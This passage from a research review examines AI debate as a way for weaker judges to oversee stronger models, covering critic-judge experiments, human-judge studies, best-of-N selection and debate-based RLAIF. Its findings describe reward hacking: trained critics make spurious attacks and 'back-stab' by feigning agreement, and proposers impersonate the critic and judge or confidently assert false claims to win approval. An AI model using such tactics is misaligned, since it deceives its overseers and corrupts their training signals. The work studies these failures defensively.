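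The evidence can't separate the effects of the two conditions. In the May experiments, the two pairs that failed to benefit both had a critic no better than the judge and a judge that stopped checking. Nobody tested a good critic with a deferential judge, or a poor critic with a careful judge. With only five pairs, the rule is best treated as a hypothesis that fits the results.

There is also reason to doubt that the successful judges checked as carefully as the reviews suggest. Their scores came within 0.03 of the critic's, which is what would happen if they mostly copied its verdicts. In the programming debates, the recall of Qwen's 35B judge was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because the critic makes its mistakes on harder problems. But in the June update, Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably "just rubber stamping"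 much of the time.

If so, the label records the critic's opinion. That matters less when the critic is honest, as it presumably was here, since nobody had trained it to win. A critic with a reason to mislead could exploit that deference. Even without such a reason, the critics sometimes traced correct code wrongly and reported faults that weren't there. In one case, the proposer pointed out the step the critic had missed, and the critic repeated its mistaken trace.

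### Using a better judge instead

A developer who can run a large model as critic can also run it as judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the judge's score from reading the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801. Debate scored 0.837 with the larger judge, about the same as with the smaller one, and its lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. Most of debate's benefit had come from giving a weak judge access to a stronger model's opinion.

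Telling the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself also exaggerated the gain. In at least one case, the 35B judge responded by inventing a fault in a correct program that both debaters had approved, overlooking a line that prevented the supposed error. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved from 0.692 to 0.774 and debate hardly changed, which cut debate's lead to 0.073. Elasky and colleagues consider 0.073 the more dependable estimate. With both the larger judge and the simpler instructions, the lead was 0.019 and no longer significant.

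Given these comparisons, a developer producing labels today should try a stronger judge first. Debate may still be useful for scalable oversight, where no equally capable judge can be trusted. Simplifying the instructions can lower the score, as it did with gpt-oss in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

### What rebuttals add to a verdict

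In the pairs where debate helped, all of the improvement came from the critic's opening. Adding the later speeches changed between 1 and 6 percent of the May verdicts. On the programming problems, the judge scored 0.846 after reading only the solution and the critic's opening, and 0.833 after reading the full debate. The shorter version cost about 2 cents per problem and the full debate about 6 cents, not counting the cost of writing the solution.

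Rebuttals led the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, to approve 104 programs it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 it would have approved, but its score didn't improve. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, and Arnesen and colleagues' judge did as well without replies as with them.

For labelling, then, a developer can have one critic examine the solution once and skip the back-and-forth. Replacing the critic with a second defender does not work as well. When Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend a solution to the programming problems, the stronger Qwen judge did not do significantly better than with ordinary consultancy, and the weaker one did worse. None of these experiments trained the critic or the proposer on the verdicts, and models trained to win may use their replies more effectively.

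### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who worked on the hidden-story debates between people and on the first successful training of debaters, raised two objections in the comments on the post about these results.

He suspected that the F1 measure favoured debate. If half the solutions are right and two judges guess at random, a judge who approves half of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90 percent gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to approve, so it could score lower for this reason alone.

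Elasky and colleagues answered this by calculating what judges would score if they approved solutions at random, at the same rates as the real judges. On the programming problems, the 35B judge approved 79.0 percent of solutions after debate and 86.4 percent after consultancy. Random judges with those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.011, whereas the observed difference was about 0.14.

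They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct solutions the judge approves to the share of incorrect ones it rejects, then subtracts 1. A random judge scores zero regardless of how often it approves. Debate was significantly better than consultancy on this measure in the same five combinations. Plain accuracy also improved in all five, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the gains, though it does make them look larger.

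Michael also objected that this is a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra machinery around it, rather than adversarial debate. Scalable oversight needs to work when a model is trying to win, and in his view experiments should test that. Elasky and colleagues accept the description. In the programming debates, they told the models that the exercise was a collaborative code review, and the 122B critic agreed with the proposer 77 percent of the time. They plan to train models in both this game and a version in which one side must lose.

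This objection holds. The experiments show that a capable second reader can improve a weak judge's labels, but they don't show that opposition improves them. They also don't show whether the labels would stay accurate once the proposer began learning what the critic and judge fail to notice.

### Human judges and unfamiliar facts

In the October 2026 study that also tested juries, Carro and colleagues assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 opposite statements about science or technology. Each copy gave three speeches of up to 100 words.

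In one pair of statements about American aviation policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The debater defending the false statement had to argue throughout as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate, it dismissed the ban by saying, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

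Before the debate, each person said whether they believed such aircraft existed and which statement about American policy was true. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers with right and wrong general beliefs. The table shows how often people chose the true statement about the specific question. The figures for the last two groups are from before they discussed their verdicts.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
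|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, before talking to two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

In the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent after debate among 92 people (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). This rise is less impressive because the group happened to start about ten points below the others. People guessing at random would match or beat its final score of 53 right answers out of 92 about one time in eleven. The difference between 57.6 percent after debate and 48.8 percent after consultancy could also easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

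Combining the three debate groups gives a better estimate. Of those 324 people, 157 (48.5 percent) were right before reading the debate and 190 (58.6 percent) were right afterwards. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Debate did help, but if these people's answers were used as labels, about four in ten would still be wrong.

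Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. That is a serious fault in a source of labels, but this was again the weak version of the baseline, because the consultant defended the false statement half the time. Confidence was more informative after debates. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 percent, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

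People with a wrong general belief gained the most in the 92-person group, rising from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, compared with 61.7 to 70.2 percent for the rest. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Debate beat consultancy by 10 percent overall, with an improvement of 15.2 percent for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 percent for sceptics. The claims in that study concerned COVID-19 and climate change, on which sceptics probably hold firmer views than most people do about supersonic aircraft. Sceptics, like the people with a wrong belief in the first study, had more room to improve, so starting points alone don't explain the contrast.

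### Transfer and voting

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the flight ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group answered correctly 58.4 percent of the time.

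The study's own test doesn't support transfer. The accuracy of 58.4 percent didn't differ significantly from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction), and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 49 to 67 percent. The claim of transfer rests on how close that accuracy is to the 57.6 percent among people who answered the debated question, but the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better. The apparent rise from 50.6 percent before the debate isn't evidence of transfer either, because people answered different questions before and after. Transfer remains possible, but this experiment was too small to detect it.

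The best human result, 65.3 percent, came from simulated juries with votes weighted by confidence. After collecting the data, the researchers sorted 216 people who had judged alone or before a discussion into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. They then calculated how each group would have voted. Simple majority voting gave 62.5 percent. The advantage of weighting is therefore two groups out of 72, and sorting the same people differently could have changed it.

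Voting on independent verdicts is at least an easy way to improve labels, but discussion did not measurably improve them. After people discussed a debate with one another, their scores went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The study tested model voting only among copies of that model, so it doesn't show whether a vote among different models would do better.

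### Model judges of the same debates

The title of Carro and colleagues' study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping. The table shows how often each model chose the true statement when the researchers hadn't told it what to believe.

| Judge | Alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
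| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. All eight models were more accurate alone than people were after a debate, probably because many of these facts were in their training data. People didn't know the facts, so the debates gave them information, much as quotations do for a judge who can't read the story. The difference between people and models is therefore at least partly a difference between judges who lack information and judges who already have it.

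Carro and colleagues instructed the judge models to hold wrong beliefs. Among judges told to believe the false general claim, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. In the same instructions, the researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these demands may conflict. A judge that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how an ordinary AI judge would label answers.

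The uninstructed results are more useful to a developer. Replacing GPT-5.2's own answers with its verdicts after debate would cut the share of wrong labels from about 15 to 10 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same change would raise it from about 15 to 21 percent, if the model's loss isn't due to chance. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from the two models' accuracy before debate, which was almost the same. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and judge on a small set of questions with known answers before using debate to label the rest, and these figures support that advice.

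Such a test should vary the order of the speeches. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3 percent of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when tested with assigned beliefs.

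## Debate verdicts as a reward: two small-scale tests

A judge that does well on test questions may do worse once models learn from its verdicts, because training strengthens whatever the judge rewards, including arguments that fool it. Two studies from 2026 tested this with proposers that write their own answers. Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic with reinforcement learning. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, imitated training by selecting from thousands of sampled arguments, without training any models.

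Both studies focus on proposer accuracy, since a more accurate judge is useful in training only if it leads to better answers.

### Propose, critique, decide

In Wells and colleagues' game, a proposer reads a competition mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution. A critic reads the solution, also reasons privately, and writes an assessment. A judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critic and the critic responds once more. In both versions, the critic speaks last before the verdict. The game is zero-sum, so the critic gains when the judge rejects the solution.

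The researchers had also considered letting both debaters propose solutions, but the two often wrote essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. Using a single solution and a critic produced real disagreements without having to assign anyone a wrong answer.

Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH. The researchers compared four ways of training the proposer.

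| Condition | What decides the proposer's reward | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | The true answer | Ceiling |
| Consultancy | The judge's verdict on the solution alone | Floor |
| Short debate | The judge's verdict after one critique | In between |
| Long debate | The judge's verdict after a critique, a reply and a final response | In between |

The consultancy is open. Wells and colleagues expected it to do worst because a weak judge would often be wrong about the solutions, making the reward noisy, and because the proposer might learn to exploit the judge's biases.

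At each training step, the models debated 64 problems eight times each. As in GRPO, each debater learned from how its reward compared with its average reward on that problem. The researchers put the cost of the long version at about $250 for 100 steps. That is cheap for reinforcement learning, but running four conditions three times each would cost about $3,000.

### Better answers from a worse judge

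Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in all four conditions. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate fell between consultancy and the verifiable reward, as expected. When Qwen itself was the judge, the conditions were too close to tell apart. That judge could already separate right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could do little to improve its verdicts.

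Meanwhile, in the long debates, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

It may seem odd that a proposer can improve while the judge rejects most of its correct work. The explanation is probably that the proposer learns from the differences between its attempts and not from their average. Suppose that 90 percent of its solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 20 percent of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.) The judge's verdict is then correct only

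0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 27.5 percent

of the time. If the proposer earns 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, its average reward is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185

A right solution earns 0.20 on average, 0.015 above the baseline of 0.185, and a wrong one earns 0.05, 0.135 below it, so training still pushes the proposer towards right answers. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point, that a judge only has to be informative on average. The signal vanishes if the judge comes to reject right and wrong solutions equally often, and Wells and colleagues' runs may have ended before that happened.

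The judge mistakenly rejected correct solutions, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones because it withholds a reward but doesn't reinforce bad reasoning.

### What the critic learned to do

Wells and colleagues read transcripts to find out why the judge had become so harsh. The critic had learned to attack every solution in strong, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It repeatedly declared that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. The researchers call this a spurious critique.

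In the long debates, the critic also learned to mislead the proposer by withholding its objection until the proposer could no longer reply. It first said that "the proposal appears correct", which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, then declared the solution incorrect in its final turn. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. The Llama judge seemed unable to resist either tactic.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. The critic is rewarded for getting the solution rejected, but not for being honest when the solution is correct. It also speaks last, which helped even untrained debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Wells and colleagues saw the same pattern with both judges and expect it with other models and tasks. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements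 simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would work or just lead to subtler tricks.

This diagnosis is plausible, but every debate they ran had both flaws, so the results can't show how much each one contributed. Giving the proposer the last word while keeping the critic's reward the same would help separate them. The back-stab clearly depends on the critic speaking last, but empty criticism might persist, since a critic that always gains from a rejection has an incentive to exaggerate whenever it speaks.

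A politer prompt for the critic is unlikely to be a lasting solution. According to Wells and colleagues, prompts determine how the models behave at the start, while the rules and rewards determine how they behave after training. They suspect that the effect of the prompts may disappear with enough training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's researchers instead limited the length of the critiques.

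Wells and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer might be able to tolerate a dishonest critic by keeping only the proposer's solutions. This wouldn't work for a developer who keeps the transcripts, because the later ones contain correct solutions followed by baseless attacks, and the verdict often sides with the attack. A model that learned to argue from these transcripts would learn to assert faults confidently without having found any.

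### How much the training runs show

Unlike the models that Guan and Hou trained, these did learn. But the published curves come from one random seed, so they show each condition only once. The researchers say that other experiments gave consistent results, but they did not run a larger analysis.

The comparison with consultancy is also somewhat biased towards debate. Wells and colleagues admit that they were partly aiming for a positive result and put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, and nobody tested the effect of removing it.

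The choice of problems is another weakness. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Qwen had largely mastered MATH before training started, so it had little left to learn about solving the problems or criticising solutions. The Google DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues restricted each piece of reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened the model. Some of the improvement could then come from the model learning to finish within the limit. Samanta and colleagues' 256-token limit caused a similar problem in training on consensus debates.

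Most importantly for the question of opposition, the study has no condition in which the critic stays fixed while the proposer learns. Debate's lead over consultancy could come from having any critic at all, even one that isn't trained to win. Wells and colleagues already knew of unpublished results from Arcadia that suggested this, and said those results counted against the importance of adversarial training, one of the main reasons for proposing debate.

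### Imitating training by selection

Arcadia Alignment made that comparison with best-of-N, which let the researchers strengthen the proposer and the critic separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question.

A weaker model judged every branch of this tree. In the main experiments it was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to say whether the solution was right by answering "yes" or "no". The score was

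P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability that the judge gave to each word. This produces a graded score from a one-word answer, so even small differences between arguments register.

The researchers calculated the outcome of best-of-n directly instead of drawing. If an item has rank r in a pool of N, counting up from the worst, and the n draws allow repeats, the chance that best-of-n selects it is

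(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw scores higher than the item. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which every draw scores lower, so the item itself was never drawn. When n is 1, every item has the same chance of being chosen. As n grows, the probability concentrates on the item with the highest score.

The ranking is reversed for the critic because its objective is to lower the proposer's score. The calculation first finds each solution's expected score after a best-of-m critic has chosen its critique, then ranks the solutions by those scores and applies best-of-n. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the selected solution is correct.

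### A tree small enough to work by hand

Suppose that there are three solutions with two critiques each. The judge's scores below are invented.

| Solution | Correct? | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Fixed critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.300 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.650 |
| C | No | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.325 |

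A fixed critic is equally likely to use either critique, so solution A's score is the average of 0.60 and 0.20. A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique unless both draws miss it, which happens a quarter of the time. Solution A's score is then

¾ × 0.20 + ¼ × 0.60 = 0.30

If the proposer uses best-of-10, it selects the top-ranked of the three solutions with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98.3 percent, and the middle one with probability 1.7 percent.

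Without a critic, the wrong solution A ranks first and the correct solution B second. Selection therefore cuts proposer accuracy from 33.3 percent, the rate expected from random choice, to 1.7 percent, while the judge's average score rises from 0.73 to 0.90. Selection alone produces this judge hacking, without any model learning.

With the fixed critic, B ranks first and accuracy rises to 98.3 percent. The best-of-2 critic lowers every score but leaves accuracy at 98.3 percent, because it only swaps the ranks of A and C, which are both wrong. An optimised critic can affect the proposer's accuracy only by changing whether a correct solution ranks above an incorrect one.

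That could happen if most critics missed an important flaw. If one critique left A's score at 1.00 and the other reduced it to 0.50, A would average 0.75 with the fixed critic, ahead of B, and 0.625 with the best-of-2 critic, behind B. In that tree, accuracy would be 1.7 percent with the fixed critic and 98.3 percent with the best-of-2 critic.

### Results for code, puzzles and proofs

The researchers used 28 questions from three sources. LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems. ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier set of the grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. In miniF2F, a model has to prove a mathematical statement in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Sonnet answered each question correctly more than 5 percent but at most 60 percent of the time, which left room for improvement.

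When the proposer was selected only for its score with the judge, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 but fell on LiveCodeBench, even as the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on both LiveCodeBench and Lean, lowering the judge's scores and raising accuracy.

A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's scores, so the judge was accepting more bad proofs. Arcadia Alignment doesn't explain this, but a dishonest defence may be unusually effective on this task. A proof can fail because it uses a lemma that isn't in Lean's library, and a judge that can't run Lean can't check whether the lemma is there. The proposer had instructions to deny accusations of such errors and never concede, so it could persuade the judge to accept a faulty proof by confidently asserting that the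 lemma exists.

In the Lean test, a proposer who spoke last seems to have got incorrect solutions accepted. Speaking last also did harm in Wells and colleagues' runs, where the critic had the last word and got correct solutions rejected.

### Criticism without competition

Strengthening the critic from a single draw to best-of-10 barely changed the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Selecting the rebuttals didn't help either. These results held across several debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet answered correctly only some of the time.

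If this holds in training, the benefit comes from having a critic, not from training it to win. The fixed critic was still hostile, because it was instructed to argue that every solution was wrong and never to concede. This would help developers, since a critic that isn't being trained can't learn empty criticism or the back-stab. The result also fits the finding of Elasky and colleagues, whose judges got nearly all of their benefit from an untrained critic's opening.

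The "fixed critic" calculation, however, averages over all the critiques in the pool, so each solution's score rests on 50 separate attacks. In a follow-up comment on the study by Arcadia Alignment, a contributor separated the effect of averaging over extra critiques, which makes the score less noisy, from the effect of selecting among them, which makes the attack stronger. Averaging had a large effect, while selection had very little, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate included a rebuttal.

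The finding is that many ordinary critiques, taken together, are about as useful as the most damaging ones. A training run that used one critique per solution would have noisier rewards, although some of that noise would cancel out over many steps. Averaging many critiques is also more like voting than debating. The contributor similarly suggests that there may be a continuum between debate and methods that combine many answers.

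### A winning counterexample that was wrong

Although the averages don't show it, the optimised critic did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. The researchers think this is because better critiques more often contained a specific input on which the program failed.

Their main example is a problem about a tree with N arms of M points each, all joined at the centre. A walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The program has to calculate how many steps it takes, on average, to visit every point. Sonnet's program used the formula

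N × M × (N × M + N − 1)

which gives the correct answer for the sample input but not in general. A weak critique tried several small cases, decided that the formula matched each of them, and insisted that it must be wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a score of 0.59. A strong critique tested two arms of one point each. It pointed out that the formula gives 6, said that the correct answer was 4, and reduced the score to zero.

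Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The walker's first step always reaches a new point, and its second returns to the centre. From there, it is equally likely to move to the visited point or the unvisited one. On average it revisits the first point once, which adds two steps, and then needs one more step to finish. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5.

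The critic was therefore right about the program and wrong about the arithmetic. The judge had to answer in one word, with no room to check the calculation, and a definite number seems to have persuaded it. Selecting for critiques like this one rewards specific claims whether or not they are true. That did no harm here because the program was wrong, but a false counterexample could just as easily persuade the judge to reject a correct program. The problem is similar to the empty criticism in Wells and colleagues' debates, although critiques like this one at least make specific claims.

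On another LiveCodeBench question, optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate. A program searched for the cheapest combination of machines using a method that can miss the true minimum. Even the strongest critique contained no input that broke the program. When no critique contains a real counterexample, selecting among them can only favour other features that sway the judge.

The researchers also let the judge reason before answering the LiveCodeBench questions. This improved its judgments when it judged solutions alone, but hardly changed the results with critics and rebuttals. They conclude that arguments from a stronger model helped the judge more than its own extra reasoning did.

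### More thinking instead of more debate

Extra rounds of debate add text, so the researchers also gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This is a natural alternative to debate, because the developer uses the tokens to find a better answer instead of arguing about the first one.

More thinking made the proposers more accurate on all three tasks. Debate still did better than more thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on Lean. The researchers attribute the Lean result to proofs needing long chains of reasoning.

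Two wins out of three is a good result for debate, since most consensus debates in earlier studies did worse than a vote or self-revision using similar compute. But the control matched the length of a single debate, not the compute used by the whole procedure. The debate condition scored each solution with 50 critiques and up to 1,000 rebuttals, while the proposer with more time to think got nothing comparable. A developer with that compute budget could also have used a stronger judge.

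Spending tokens on thinking improves the solutions that the proposer writes, while spending them on a critic helps the judge choose among those solutions. Even with better solutions, selecting with the judge alone led to overfitting on two of the three tasks. Overfitting gets worse as selection gets stronger, so it matters more in training than when a model answers one question. A developer could also combine thinking with a critic, and nothing in the Lean result suggests that a critic would make a thinking proposer worse off.

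### Why a fixed critic may stop being enough

Arcadia Alignment regards the question of critic optimisation as open. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, debate with a fixed critic and rebuttal brought accuracy close to its maximum, so a stronger critic had little left to improve. Harder questions might leave more room for improvement.

The proposer may also not have been under enough optimization pressure. With enough training, a proposer could learn to make the mistakes that a fixed critic tends to overlook, and a critic that kept adapting would become necessary only then. On some tasks, the accuracy curve with a critic was beginning to bend downwards as selection increased, which may be an early sign of this.

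Small benefits would have been hard to detect in any case. Stronger selection makes the results depend on fewer of the 50 critiques, so they become noisier just as the effect should be growing. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, an optimised critic seemed to help slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

Selection also differs from training in ways that could favour either side. It can only pick critiques that the model already sometimes writes, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually build up behaviour that the original model almost never shows. It also treats each question separately, so it can't find a trick that works on every question. The back-stab could not have appeared, because the critic spoke only once and was told not to concede. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics often raised several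 false flaws before they reached a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. A critic that could reason first might gain more from optimisation.

A later paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports preliminary training runs in which fixed critics did no better than no critic at all. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The result would make sense if a proposer eventually learns to get past a critic that never changes.

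But they give no figures for these runs and mention them in the same sentence as experiments that allowed draws. They also don't report averaging many critiques of each solution, which produced most of the benefit in Arcadia's experiments. The deciding test would be to train the same proposer against one fixed critique, an average of many fixed critiques, and a critic that learns, with equal computation for all three.

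## Google DeepMind's test of debate training against judge hacking

In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported training more capable models than these on debate verdicts, using harder problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's score is the reward, so the reward hacking in its title is judge hacking. In these runs, the judge stayed reliable when a critic trained alongside the proposer and became unreliable without a critic.

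### How the training worked

A single model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each problem had a known final answer, but in the debate runs the researchers used these answers only to measure progress.

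The model trained on half of the problems, and the other half were held out for validation. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the validation problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

The game is the same as the short debate in the runs on MATH, with a solution, one critique and a verdict. The judge decides whether the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning behind it. It gives eight separate verdicts, and the proposer's reward is the share that favour the proposer. If six of the eight do, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The critic also loses reward for exceeding a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

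The critic's default instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It had to point out the one error that changed the answer, or confirm that the solution was right. Under alternative instructions, it had to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it had to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without saying that it had found none.

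The choice of instructions made no difference in the end. Early in training the critic often conceded, but it got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to attack under both sets of instructions. This is consistent with the smaller 2026 runs on MATH, which suggested that the effect of prompts may fade with training.

### Measuring the judge

Like Elasky and colleagues, the researchers needed a measure that doesn't flatter a judge for approving everything. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

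MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge approves and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it approves and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.) Its MCC is

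(70 × 15 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 75 × 25 × 20) = 0.58

If the proposer learns to fool the judge into approving 24 of the 25 wrong solutions along with all 75 correct ones, the MCC falls to 0.17, while plain accuracy falls only from 85 to 76 percent. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect hacking by either side.

### Training without a critic

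In the baseline, the proposer wrote solutions for the judge, with no critic involved. The proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The accuracy of the proposer's answers soon peaked and then declined.

One printed solution shows what the proposer had learned. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, one at a time, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing several others. Including those cases gives 704.

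The proposer then added comments on behalf of the other players, including "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in this run. The judge approved the answer. Its explanation placed letter 9 last, although the solution had placed it first, and the judge overlooked the contradiction.

The proposer impersonated the judge or the critic in this way about 90 percent of the time once it was 30 percent of the way through training, and almost always by the 60 percent mark. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

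### Training with a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer. The proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed there. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not start impersonating the other players.

In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no three positive numbers reach that limit. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution, although neither it nor the critic had worked out the true minimum, which is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

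The critic also learned to make less useful critiques that quibbled about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. These sometimes swayed a few of the judge's eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

The researchers also had the proposer and critic play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40 percent. They found no clear signs of the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. But the test paired only versions close together in training, so it could have missed a slow cycle.

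### How much higher the peak was

The table gives the highest validation accuracy for each way of training. Training on true answers serves as an approximate ceiling.

| What decides the proposer's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| The judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| The true answer | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

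Debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45 percent

of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The 45 percent is imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single run. If its true peak were at the lower end of the interval, debate would have closed 66 percent of the gap.

The researchers estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak. They admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The four debate runs also had different word limits or instructions, although the results were similar.

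The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers consider it less important than accuracy staying near its peak. They found each peak by checking the proposer's work against true answers. A developer training on tasks without answers would see only the reward. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the developer would have no reason to stop at the peak. With debate, a developer could stop at almost any point after accuracy levelled off and get nearly the best model. The table therefore understates debate's practical advantage, because it uses the baseline's peak accuracy, which such a developer couldn't identify.

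### Slower learning as another explanation

Some of this stability may come from slower training. Training two players was less stable, so the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, while the rest trained it to write critiques.

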